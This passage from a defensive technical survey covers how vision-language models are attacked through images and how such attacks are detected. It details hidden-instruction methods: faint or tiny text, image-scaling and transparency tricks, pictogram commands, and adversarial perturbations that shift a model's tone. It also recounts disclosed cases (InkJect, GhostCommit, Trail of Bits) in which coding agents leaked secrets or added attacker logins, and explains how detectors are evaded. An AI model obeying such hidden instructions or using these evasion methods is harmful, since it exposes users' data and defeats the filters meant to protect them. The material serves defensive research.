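2. Make several coarser ("squeezed") copies and run the classifier on each.
3. For each copy, add up the differences between its class probabilities and the original's, ignoring signs.
4. Take the largest total as the score, and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, with p(x) for the list of class probabilities and s₁, s₂, … for the squeezing operations,

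score(x) = maxⱼ Σ_c |p_c(x) − p_c(sⱼ(x))|.

The score runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards.

One way to squeeze an image is to reduce its colour depth. With 4 bits instead of 8, each colour value has only 16 possible levels, 17 apart. A pixel at 120 becomes 119, and it still becomes 119 if an attacker has raised it to 124, so that change disappears. But a pixel at 126 becomes 119, and if the attacker has raised it to 130, it becomes 136. Squeezing therefore erases some of the attacker's changes and enlarges others, so the result is no longer the pattern the attacker calculated. A second method, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. A third averages similar patches from a wider area.

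Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that a classifier labels it a cat:

| Version of the image | Dog | Cat | Fox | Difference from the unsqueezed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsqueezed | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | – |
| Reduced colour depth | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Median smoothing | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.34 |

The score is 1.34, which is above the threshold of about 1.21 that Xu and colleagues used on ImageNet photographs, so their detector would flag this image. A clean photograph whose probabilities moved from 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.86, 0.10 and 0.04 would score only 0.08.

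Xu and colleagues chose each threshold so that at most 5% of a set of clean images exceeded it. For handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.003 was enough. Photographs needed one about 400 times as high, because squeezing also changes the classifier's output on clean images. Median smoothing alone cut its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 69.7% to 65.4%. The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on digits, 85% on the small colour pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection and 86% on ImageNet, where its false-positive rate was 8.3%, above the 5% target. It did worst against the simplest attack, which takes a single step, catching 43% of successful cases on ImageNet and 21% on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspected that squeezing could not undo this attack's larger changes.

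The method does not carry over easily to models that answer in text. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to compare a model's captions before and after squeezing. The adapted method was right between 51% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since half the test images were clean. Captions are probably harder to compare than lists of probabilities because they can differ in wording without differing in meaning. The idea of checking stability has lasted better than the original detector, and newer methods apply it to the encoder's output.

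### Distance from clean images

An encoder converts an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, so each image is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Clean images occupy only a small part of this space. A detector can record where they lie and measure how far a new image is from them.

Ordinary distance can mislead here, because some of the numbers vary a lot and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

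d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Here z is the new image's embedding, μ is the average embedding of clean images, and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Image A has the values 2 and 2, and image B has 1 and −1. B is closer to the average in ordinary distance (1.4 against 2.8). But the two numbers usually have the same sign in clean images, so B's combination is much more unusual, and its Mahalanobis distance is 4.5 against 2.1 for A.

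Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how clean images are spread around the new one. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle gives it four times the area, and in solid space, doubling the radius of a ball gives it eight times the volume. The rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance therefore gives an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill near a point. With r₁ to r_k for the distances to the k nearest clean images and r_max for the largest of them, the usual estimate is

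LID = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rⱼ/r_max)]⁻¹.

If the four nearest clean images are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 12.5. A high estimate is suspicious because the second pattern is typical of a point outside the cluster, from which all the clean images are about equally far away.

Researchers proposed both measures in 2018 as detectors for ordinary image classifiers. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to models that link images and text, along with two simpler scores. One is the average distance to the ten nearest clean images, and the other estimates how densely clean images fill the surrounding space. The Mahalanobis distance uses the whole clean set, while the other scores compare each image with a random batch of 64 or 128 clean images.

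They also offer a theorem that an altered image lies further, on average, from a random clean image than the original did. Their argument is that encoders such as CLIP's use a few directions of the embedding space heavily and the rest very little, and that perturbations tend to push images in the little-used directions. Moving an image out of the region where clean images lie would not be enough to increase its average distance from them. For example, the centre of a circle is only one radius from every point on the circle, while the points themselves are on average about 1.27 radii apart. The theorem also assumes that embeddings are roughly Gaussian, so the experiments are better evidence.

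In those experiments, the average-distance score had an AUC of at least 99.6% on all five image collections for one version of CLIP at a budget of 8/255. It could catch 95% of attacked images with a false-positive rate of 1.6% or less.

Attacks on ALBEF, a model that merges image and text in an additional encoder, were harder to detect. When the attack targeted the merged representation, the average-distance score fell to an AUC of 51.9% on ImageNet, close to guessing, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 81.4%. Both scores use the image encoder's output, but this attack has most of its effect later in the model, so any filter that uses only the encoder's output has the same weakness.

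Detection weakened in some of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' tests when the attacker knew the score, although they describe the method as robust to such attackers. For attacks on the image encoder, the average-distance AUC on one photograph collection fell from 96–100% to 51–68%. The AUC for LID stayed at 84–95% on another collection but dropped to 32% in one test on the first, which means that attacked images usually received cleaner scores than unaltered ones.

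Distance methods also need suitable clean images for comparison. In these tests, the reference images came from the same collections as the test images, but a filter for mixed incoming files has no such collection. An unsuitable threshold can cause many false alarms, as with the detector described earlier that flagged 57% of clean satellite images.

### Unrelated questions and redrawn pictures

A vision-language model offers a detector more evidence than a classifier does, because anyone operating the model can ask it questions. *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) asks an arbitrary yes-or-no question unrelated to the image, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignores the answer. It records only the model's attention over the image while the model produces the first word. Attention is the set of weights the model uses to determine how much each part of its input influences the word it is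 producing.

In the researchers' main test model, InstructBLIP, the language part receives each image as 32 units. It has 32 layers, which gives 1,024 attention values per image. On clean images, yes-or-no questions produced a more regular attention pattern than questions about numbers or other details. Perturbations visibly disturbed this pattern. The researchers attacked 5,000 images, then trained a linear classifier to separate the disturbed patterns from 5,000 clean ones.

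The classifier caught 96.5% of attacked images at a budget of 8/255. Smaller changes often escaped it:

| Budget, in levels out of 255 | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38.2% |
| 4 | 82.8% |
| 8 | 96.5% |
| 16 | 98.5% |

The false-positive rate in Zhang and colleagues' tests seems to depend on which dataset the clean images come from. In almost all their results, it was about 1% on photographs from COCO, which also supplied the training images, and 10% on ImageNet. They attribute one rise from 1% to 10% to a change in the attack, but the attack cannot affect a rate measured only on clean images. With ten clean images for every attacked one, a 10% rate makes about half the alarms false. Flagging an image only if three different questions all raised an alarm cut the ImageNet rate to 5.7%, but it also lowered the detection rate for one attack from 93.8% to 90.3%.

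PIP also detected attacks made on other models. It caught 98% to 100% of 200 images from a transfer attack that had fooled GPT-4V about 45% of the time, and its false-positive rates were 4% to 11%. The operator needs access to the model's attention values and has to train a separate detector for each model, because the layout of attention differs between models.

MirrorCheck, the detector that Fares and colleagues proposed, needs only the model's answer. It asks the model to caption the image, gives the caption to an image generator, and compares the generated picture with the original. If a perturbation has made the model describe a dog as a bus, the generator draws a bus, which looks nothing like the dog. The comparison uses the embeddings of both pictures:

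similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b are the two embeddings. This quantity, the cosine similarity, is 1 when they point in the same direction. MirrorCheck averages it over several encoders and flags images with a low result. It picks the encoders at random and adds slight noise to them, so that an attacker cannot prepare for a fixed set.

In one typical setting with the model BLIP-2, the average similarity was 0.71 for clean images and between 0.35 and 0.47 for attacked ones. The gap was much smaller on MiniGPT-4 (0.63 against 0.55), where the detector was right only 62% to 67% of the time on test sets that were half clean. Its best settings reached 90% accuracy or more on most of the other vision-language models, but stayed below 85% on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. The comparison with rival detectors probably makes it look better than it is, because in ten of the twelve tests the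 figure given for its randomised version matches the best of 15 settings.

The full procedure took about 15 seconds per image, far too slow for a busy filter, although Fares and colleagues report a faster version that took 1.2 seconds. More fundamentally, a caption leaves out most of what a dense image contains. A generator given the caption "a page from a technical report" will not reproduce the page, so clean documents, maps and charts could easily score as badly as attacked photographs.

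PIP and MirrorCheck date from 2024, and most of the models in their tests came out in 2023, so their detection rates show how well the methods worked on those models. Both methods could run on newer models, but the thresholds and error rates would need to be measured again.

### A profile of responses to general phrases

The detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose combines several of these ideas. It works with CLIP-style models and compares each image with 70 general phrases in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. For each image, the model produces 70 similarity scores, and the detector condenses them, together with a few measurements of the embedding, into 43 numbers:

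| Group of features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Category statistics | 28 | For each category, the total of its positive scores, the average, the spread and the highest score |
| Concentration | 2 | How evenly the scores spread over the categories, and the gap between the top two |
| Related phrases | 5 | Whether phrases with similar meanings have similar scores |
| Smoothing | 3 | How the scores change when each is blended with those of related phrases |
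| Distance from clean images | 2 | The squared Mahalanobis distance for each of the two leading categories |
| Stability | 2 | How far the embedding and the scores move when the image changes slightly |
| Length of the embedding | 1 | The overall size of the encoder's output |

The features for related phrases rest on a simple expectation. A picture that matches "car" should match "truck" fairly well too. The detector links each phrase to those closest in meaning and adds up the squared differences between linked scores:

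E = Σ wᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)²,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two linked phrases and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. With a strength of 1, scores of 0.28 and 0.27 add 0.0001 to the total, while 0.28 and 0.15 add 0.0169. An attacker who pushes an image towards one label has no particular reason to keep such neighbours in step.

No single feature is likely to be enough to identify an attack. Entropy, which measures how concentrated the scores are, reaches its maximum of 1.946 when they are spread evenly over the seven categories. It was 1.923 for the researchers' example test image, so the leading category may barely stand out even in an ordinary case. A small neural network with three hidden layers therefore learns which combinations of the 43 numbers indicate an attack. The underlying image-text model stays unchanged.

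Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on three image collections, three encoders and five attacks. One was Carlini and Wagner's attack, familiar from the steganalysis tests. PGD and MI-FGSM adjust pixels in repeated small steps, AutoAttack combines several methods, and Flow bends the picture slightly instead of changing its colours. For the attacks with a fixed pixel budget, the limit was about 8 or 10 levels out of 255. In one set of tests, the detector trained on the same attack that it later faced. In another, it trained only on PGD and faced the other four. The researchers also tried a much simpler detector that uses only the classifier's confidence in its top label. The AUC ranges were:

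| Collection | Attack known from training | Attack new to the detector | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7–99.95% | 90.4–97.8% | 65.9–95.8% |
| STL-10 | 95.4–99.8% | 90.1–98.5% | 58.3–91.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 91.0–99.95% | 90.1–99.8% | 68.1–99.98% |

The results on new attacks are the most useful, because the operator of a filter rarely knows which attack to expect. The detector's AUC stays above 90% on four unfamiliar attacks, which suggests that it has learned something more general than the traces left by one attack program.

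The simple confidence score compares better with the full detector than the overall ranges suggest. On Tiny-ImageNet, it beat the full detector in 6 of the 15 combinations of encoder and attack when the attack was known, and in 8 of 12 when it was not. It was weaker on the other two datasets, especially against Carlini and Wagner's attack, where its AUC was between 58% and 74%. The full detector's 43 features therefore improve consistency more than they raise the best score. Since the confidence score takes almost no computation, an operator should compare any new detector with it before adopting something more elaborate.

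The images are also much smaller than the 224 × 224 pixels that CLIP's encoder commonly takes. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32, Tiny-ImageNet images are 64 × 64 and STL-10 images are 96 × 96. Such small images have little fine detail when enlarged, so adversarial noise may stand out more than it would in a full-size photograph. Every attack in the study also aimed to produce a wrong label.

Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 98.7% and caught 92.9% of attacked images at a false-positive rate of 5%. This is the only detection rate the paper gives at a fixed false-positive rate. A filter that screens many images might need a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, and the 5% result is little evidence of how well the detector would work at that level.

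In the same experiment, the category statistics and concentration measures alone caught 74.1% of attacks. Adding the stability features raised this to 88.3%, the largest gain from any single addition. Like feature squeezing, these features measure how much the response changes when the picture is altered, in this case by a shift, a blur or a change in contrast. Computing them requires three extra passes through the encoder.

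When the attacker took the detector into account, its mean AUC across three attacks dropped to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. Distance-based detectors did worse under the same protocol, with mean AUCs between 65% and 75%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the adapted attacks only briefly, and a more determined attacker might lower these scores further, as has happened with many earlier detectors.

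### Pictures that the model still describes correctly

Nearly all these tests used attacks that make a model mislabel or misdescribe a picture, but an attacker may want to change the tone or viewpoint of a model's answers while leaving the facts of the picture mostly intact. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025; a different team from the one behind PIP) presents perturbations that do this. In one example, a user asks how a sharp drop in a share-price chart might affect investors. LLaVA's answer warns of falling confidence when it is given the clean chart, but describes the drop as an opportunity to buy when it is given an altered copy that looks the same.

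Such an image contains a computed perturbation that acts as a hidden instruction. It has no words for a text scanner to find, but the model behaves as though told to "talk with a positive spin". The researchers tried twelve instructions on three open models. On MiniGPT-4, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 18% to 44%, and the share with a negative tone from 16% to 33%. An instruction to answer in Spanish worked 80% of the time, and one to promote a cryptocurrency scheme worked 51% of the time. Other attempts failed. Negative answers from LLaVA rose only from 3% to 5%, and images made on MiniGPT-4 did not make GPT-4o's answers more positive or noticeably more negative.

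The main experiments allowed changes of up to 32 levels, four times the typical budget, which a viewer might notice on a plain background. When the limit was 16 levels, positive answers reached only 26%.

MirrorCheck would probably miss most of these images because it detects mismatches between caption and picture. Here, a separate language model judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the picture and the question. A caption with the right content but a cheerful tone would still lead the image generator to draw roughly the right scene.

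Methods that examine the encoder's output have a better chance. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each clean picture's embedding and those of three other kinds of image:

| Compared with the clean picture | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same picture after ordinary edits | 0.685 | 0.414 | 0.427 |
| The same picture with a hidden instruction | 0.580 | 0.335 | 0.269 |
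| An unrelated picture | 0.535 | 0.230 | 0.181 |

On MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, the altered picture's embedding was so far from the original's that the gap was closer to that of an unrelated picture than to that of an ordinary edit. Distance from clean images might therefore reveal the perturbation even when the description stays right. PIP might also respond, since it uses attention and doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. The response-profile detector is harder to predict because its 70 phrases concern what a picture shows rather than tone, but its stability features could still respond. These are reasoned guesses, since the USENIX study tested none of these four detectors.

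The researchers also tested their own stability check, which compressed, blurred, flipped or otherwise edited each picture and compared its embeddings before and after. These edits should change a manipulated picture's embedding more than a clean one's. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.860 for clean pictures and 0.605 for manipulated ones, and on InstructBLIP it was 0.496 and 0.310. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.452 and 0.396, and the values varied so much that the two groups overlapped heavily. If the values follow a bell curve, this overlap corresponds to an AUC of only about 60%.

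The results depended heavily on the choice of edit. Flipping the picture left to right gave the clearest separation on MiniGPT-4, with 0.990 for clean pictures and 0.706 for altered ones. Changing the colours on LLaVA gave the wrong result, because clean pictures moved more than altered ones. The researchers report averages but no detection or false-positive rates. They also give 0.685 elsewhere for what appears to be the same comparison of clean MiniGPT-4 pictures with their edited versions. If that figure is right, the gap between clean and altered pictures is much smaller than 0.860 suggests.

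The paper's other defence tests altered every image before the model processed it, without trying to detect manipulation. JPEG compression reduced positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for clean images, and negative answers from 33% to 10%. DiffPure, which uses an image generator to remove noise, gave similar results. The paper's own figures contradict its claim that adding random noise also blocked the attack, since positive answers rose to 66% and negative ones barely changed, at 32%. A version of the attack that adds a patch visible to people largely survived compression, with 52% positive answers.

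The compression result suggests a way to adapt feature squeezing to this kind of attack. A filter could send the model the same question with the original file and with a compressed copy, then compare the tone of the two answers as well as their content. One question would not be enough, because clean pictures also produce positive answers 18% of the time and a model's wording varies. A consistent shift over many questions would be better evidence, but each extra question requires two more runs of the full model.

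## Finding instructions that models can read and people cannot see

The perturbations that change a model's tone contain no words, so a text scanner finds nothing in them. Many hidden instructions are simpler and use ordinary text. Sometimes the text is too faint or small for a person to notice. In other cases, the person and the model receive different pictures because software has resized the file or handled its transparency differently. The best approach for a filter is usually to recreate the picture the model receives and read any text in it.

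### Faint and tiny text

The technique is about as old as widely available vision-language models. In October 2023, Riley Goodside used white text on a white picture to tell the model to say that it didn't know what the text said and to mention a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora. The model did so. The two whites have to differ slightly, because text in exactly the background colour would not change the pixels. *AI 黑魔法（10）* (Vivian, 2026), a Chinese-language article for developers, recounts this case and a 2025 study in which Clusmann and colleagues printed instructions on medical images in type as small as 6 points, sometimes black on black.

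In March 2026, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured how small and faint such text can be before a model stops obeying it. They added instructions to everyday photographs and sent each image to GPT-4-turbo five times per setting, with no question from a user. An attempt succeeded if the model produced the attacker's phrase instead of describing the photograph. In bright purple letters, starting at full size, the twelve instructions worked between 73% and 100% of the time. The researchers then shrank the letters, using eight of the most reliable instructions:

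| Letter size, as a share of full size | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.15 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 0% |

The experiments also used text in colours close to the background. When every pixel of text followed the colour of the pixel beneath it, the model obeyed at most 10% of the time. When all the letters had one colour, 20 levels brighter than the average of the surrounding area, the best wording of the instruction succeeded 64% of the time. The success rate fell to 52% at 15 levels and 18% with no added brightness.

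Attackers therefore lose reliability as they make the text harder to see, which helps the defender. The exact limits are less useful, because GPT-4-turbo is several generations old and newer models can probably read smaller text. The test was also easier for the attacker because it included no user question to compete with the hidden instruction. Nagaraja and colleagues report no test with human viewers, so it is unclear how many people would miss letters 20 levels brighter than their background.

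A detector for this kind of text first raises the contrast, then runs text recognition, then checks whether the recovered words form an instruction. A common way to raise contrast is to stretch the values in a small window around each pixel to the full range:

v′ = 255 × (v − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the darkest and brightest values in the window. In one example from the study, the background has a red value of 37 and the text has 57. If the values in the window run from 30 to 65, the background becomes 51 and the text 197, so a gap of 20 levels grows to 146. The window has to be small. Across a whole photograph with black shadows and a white sky, min and max are already 0 and 255, and the formula changes nothing. For tiny text, the detector also enlarges the picture and repeats the process at several sizes.

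Stretching also amplifies camera noise, so the text recogniser will sometimes find stray letters in an empty sky. Harmless pictures contain many real commands too, such as "Stop" on a road sign or "Sign here" on a form. A detector can reduce both kinds of false alarm by also running text recognition on the original picture. A person probably could not see words that appear only in the enhanced copy. An instruction among them has few innocent explanations, though it could be a watermark or print showing through from the back of a scanned page.

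Nagaraja and colleagues recommend text recognition as a defence but did not test it, so they report no detection or false-positive rate. In video, an instruction can also appear in a single frame that the filter never samples.

### The disclosures of July 2026

Two disclosures in July 2026 showed where text scanning fails in practice. The security company DeepKeep announced the first, InkJect, in a PR Newswire release on 1 July. The main accounts, including *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026), repeat that announcement. An attacker places an image with near-invisible instructions in a public code repository, and a model opens the image while doing a programming task. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use.

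DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible and notified OpenAI and Anthropic. It says success rates varied between models, but Davison's account includes no figures, so the announcement shows that the attack can work but not how often. DeepKeep found only one earlier academic paper on this type of attack, according to ThreatCluster's *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect*. That is hard to reconcile with the medical and March studies, unless by "this type of attack" DeepKeep means something much narrower than instructions hidden in images.

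Skewing the text or distorting its perspective was enough to get it past scanners based on text recognition, though the models could still read it. A text recogniser therefore has to read at least as well as the model it protects. One solution is to have a second vision-language model transcribe every word in the picture. That model might obey the text instead of copying it, so it should have no access to tools, and its output should go only to the filter that checks for instructions.

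GhostCommit, the second disclosure, came from the ASSET Research Group, whose announcement opens with "Nobody looks at images," as quoted in NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The researchers first tried to add a plain-text instruction to a software project, telling AI coding agents to leak its passwords and keys. Two automated reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, caught it immediately, according to *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, a Cyber Security News article. The researchers then moved the harmful part into an image and left only a harmless-looking reference to it in the text. The reviewers never open image files, so the change passed. A coding agent later opened the image and wrote the secrets into the program's code as a list of numbers, according to OffSeq's *'Ghostcommit' hides prompt injection in images to fool AI agents, steal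 secrets*.

The reviewers could recognise the instruction as malicious only when it was given as text, so the image didn't need faint lettering or any other visual trick. The missing step was to extract the words from the image and run them through the existing check. That check should also cover the surrounding text, since an instruction split between two files can look harmless in each.

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when it ran in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, but refused to follow the instruction in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried. The software around a model can thus matter as much as the model, and a test of the model alone would have missed the difference. Refusal is still a weak substitute for a filter. Underhill's *Cisco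 Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* (May 2026) describes Cisco research in which nearly invisible changes to an image got past models' safety mechanisms.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

An image-scaling attack hides a picture that appears only when software shrinks the image containing it. Nearest-neighbour sampling, the simplest way to shrink an image, keeps some pixels and discards the rest. When it reduces a 1,024 × 1,024 image to 256 × 256, it keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block. An attacker who changes only those pixels, about 6% of the total, can therefore control the model's whole input.

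Suppose every pixel in a patch of sky has the value 120, and an attacker sets the sampled pixel in each block to 20. Each block's average falls by about 6 levels, so the sky looks slightly darker at normal viewing size. In the shrunken copy, the patch is almost black. The attacker can write high-contrast text in the copy by choosing which blocks to darken.

The attacker has two goals, according to *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020). The altered file must look like the original, and its shrunken copy must look like a picture of the attacker's choice. With S for the original, Δ for the change and T for the chosen picture, the attack amounts to

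minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here ‖Δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes. In this formula, ε limits the error in the shrunken copy, but in the definition of a perturbation it limits the change to the file.

The attacker has to know the resizing method and the output size but nothing about the model. Training a model to resist perturbations does not help, because the shrunken copy is a clear picture of something else. Other common resizing methods, bilinear and bicubic, blend several pixels into one. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) attributes attacks on these methods to the same root cause. They can also give many of the original pixels little or no weight, depending on how far they shrink the image.

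The more a system shrinks an image, the easier it is to hide an attack in it. The scanned page in the earlier example lost only about a quarter of its pixels, so with nearest-neighbour sampling an attacker would have to control the other three quarters, and the changes would be plainly visible. If a system instead shrinks an image from 4,000 pixels on each side to 224, the attacker has to control only about 0.3% of the pixels. Limiting the size of uploads therefore removes much of the risk.

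### Tests for scaling attacks

The best-known detector comes from Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*. It runs three tests and takes a majority vote.

The first test shrinks the image, enlarges it to its original size and measures the average squared difference between the two versions. A clean patch of sky stays at about 120, so the difference is near zero. In the attacked patch, every pixel becomes 20, so 15 pixels in each block of 16 differ from the original by 100, and the average squared difference is 100² × 15/16 = 9,375. The researchers' threshold was about 1,715, and clean photographs averaged 219.

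The second test replaces each small group of pixels with its darkest value and compares the result with the original. A clean photograph changes little, but in an attacked one the hidden picture's dark pixels spread over their neighbours, so the result no longer matches the original.

For the third test, the detector calculates the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of waves. A clean photograph usually has one bright point at the centre of its spectrum. Altering pixels at regular intervals adds other bright points, so the detector flags any image with at least two.

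Kim and colleagues set the thresholds on one image collection and tested them on another, using 1,000 attacked images. The vote was right 99.9% of the time when the thresholds were based on examples of the attack, and 99.8% when they were based only on clean images. The whole procedure took less than 0.2 seconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer.

Three years later, Quiring and colleagues repeated the tests with several resizing methods from three software libraries and found much lower accuracy for most of the methods. Half their test images were clean, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. SSIM, in the table, measures similarity in brightness, contrast and structure together.

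| Test | Accuracy in the 2020 study | Accuracy in the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and re-enlarge, squared difference | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Shrink and re-enlarge, SSIM | 99.0% | 76.2% |
| Darkest-value filter, squared difference | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| Darkest-value filter, SSIM | 99.3% | 85.2% |
| Count of bright points in the spectrum | 98.9% | 50.0% |

Only the first version of the shrinking test did about as well in the retest as before. The spectrum test raised no false alarms, so its 50% accuracy means it missed every attack. Quiring and colleagues note that clean photographs can also have several bright points in their spectra, but that would cause false alarms, not missed attacks. The two teams may have processed the spectrum differently.

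The spectrum is still useful if the detector checks the right positions. When a system shrinks 1,024 pixels to 256, the altered pixels are four apart, so the pattern repeats 256 times across the image. The extra bright points must therefore lie 256 or 512 steps from the centre, horizontally, vertically or both. Quiring and colleagues built a test that measures how close the brightest points are to these positions. It classified every test image correctly, but only about 290 of those images were clean, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1%.

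Results were worse when the attack changed only a small part of the shrunken picture, in this case by adding a small black square. The best test classified 89.8% of the images correctly, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The researchers describe this as a detection rate of 90%, but half the images were clean, so the test caught about 81% of the attacks. This result is probably the better guide to how well the test would find hidden instructions, because a hidden sentence may also occupy only part of a picture.

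The spectrum tests fail against an attacker who designs the image to avoid them. A different test from the same study works better against such an attacker. It replaces each pixel that the resizing method would sample with the median of its neighbours, then compares the result with the original. It was right 99.8% of the time on attacks that replaced the whole picture, but no better than guessing on small local changes.

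A filter can look for hidden instructions more directly by making the shrunken copy, running text recognition on both the copy and the original, and flagging any instruction that appears only in the copy. This works only if the filter uses exactly the same resizing software and settings as the model's system.

### Preventing the attack, and its use on deployed systems

An operator who controls the resizing can prevent most of these attacks without detecting them. Quiring examined two ways to do this in 2020, and Quiring and colleagues summarise both in their later paper. One is area scaling, which gives every pixel in a block the same weight. In the sky example, the shrunken pixel would be 114 instead of 20, and an attacker who wanted 20 would have to darken the whole block. The other is to rebuild the sampled pixels from their neighbours before shrinking the picture. This worked even against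 attackers who knew about it, because they had to alter the neighbouring pixels too, which made the attack visible.

Kim and colleagues object that a new resizing method may not be compatible with existing systems and that rebuilding pixels lowers image quality. They also note that area scaling can leave faint traces of the hidden picture. In the sky example, the text is still there after scaling, though very faint, with a value of 114 against 120. A filter that uses area scaling should therefore also keep the contrast check.

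In August 2025, image-scaling attacks still worked on widely used products. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) lists successful attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture. The shrunken copy contained an instruction, which the tool followed by sending data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address. The tool did not ask for confirmation because it was configured to approve such actions automatically.

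Trail of Bits reports demonstrations rather than success rates, and the companies may have changed their systems since. Its researchers found that software libraries implement the same resizing methods differently, so they had to identify which implementation each product used. Anyone designing a filter for a model they do not run has to do the same. Trail of Bits advises against looking for the least vulnerable resizing method, especially because scaling attacks are not limited to nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. It recommends that developers limit upload dimensions and avoid shrinking images at all.

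### Transparency and metadata

Some image formats store a fourth number for each pixel, called alpha, which sets how opaque the pixel is. It usually runs from 0 (invisible) to 255 (solid). PNG, WEBP and GIF, three of the four formats that OpenAI accepts, support transparency in some form. Viewing software mixes each pixel with whatever is behind it:

displayed value = a × colour + (1 − a) × background, with a = alpha/255.

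The software that prepares an image for a model may use a different background or ignore alpha, so a person and a model can receive quite different pictures from one file. In one example from *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Images to Manipulate AI Recommender Systems* (Noever and McKee, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro misread a picture of an airport runway as a mushroom cloud.

To detect this, a filter can flatten the image, which means mixing it permanently with a background, on several different backgrounds and compare the results. It also needs a copy that ignores transparency, as three kinds of pixel show:

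| Pixel | On white | On black | Transparency ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible white (colour 255, alpha 0) | 255 | 0 | 255 |
| Invisible black (colour 0, alpha 0) | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-transparent white (colour 255, alpha 128) | 255 | 128 | 255 |

Suppose an image is filled with fully transparent white pixels. A message added in half-transparent white appears only on a black background. A message added in fully transparent black is invisible on every background, but becomes black text on white when software ignores transparency. A filter that tested only different backgrounds would miss the second message.

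Measuring how many pixels differ between the copies would cause many false alarms, because an ordinary black logo on a transparent background disappears when displayed on black. A better filter would run text recognition on each copy and look for instructions missing from the version people see. This won't catch a hidden picture without words, so the filter could also compare an image encoder's output for each copy.

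Noever and McKee suggest both flattening and alternating backgrounds, but they give no detection rates. Their article mixes a simulated exercise about a fictional criminal group with examples from real products, so it is better evidence that the mismatch exists than of how often attackers could exploit it. Flattening every image once and giving that copy to both the user and the model removes the mismatch, but it also removes any transparency the files legitimately need.

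Text can also reach a model from outside the picture. Vivian notes that some systems send the file name and metadata, such as a description field, along with the image. A filter can check these with the same tools it uses for other text, or remove them when it re-encodes the file.

### Instructions without words

All these checks rely on text recognition, which fails if the instruction contains no text. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* demonstrates instructions written as picture puzzles. A printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, world". A cat next to a document stood for "cat", the Unix command that displays a file, and a bin next to a document stood for deleting a file.

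A text recogniser finds nothing in these pictures, even after the filter enlarges them or raises the contrast, because they contain no letters. The model connects the pictures to words because it learned in training to represent related images and text in similar ways. NVIDIA points to models such as Llama 4, which process images and text together from the start, and to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can reason about images. The ability to solve visual puzzles is part of what makes these models useful, so developers are unlikely to remove it through training.

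NVIDIA gives no success rates. The demonstrations show that models can work out what such a puzzle means, but they are weaker evidence that a model would act on one when a user has asked for something else. Puzzles are also an awkward way to express anything specific, such as the email address where a model should send stolen data.

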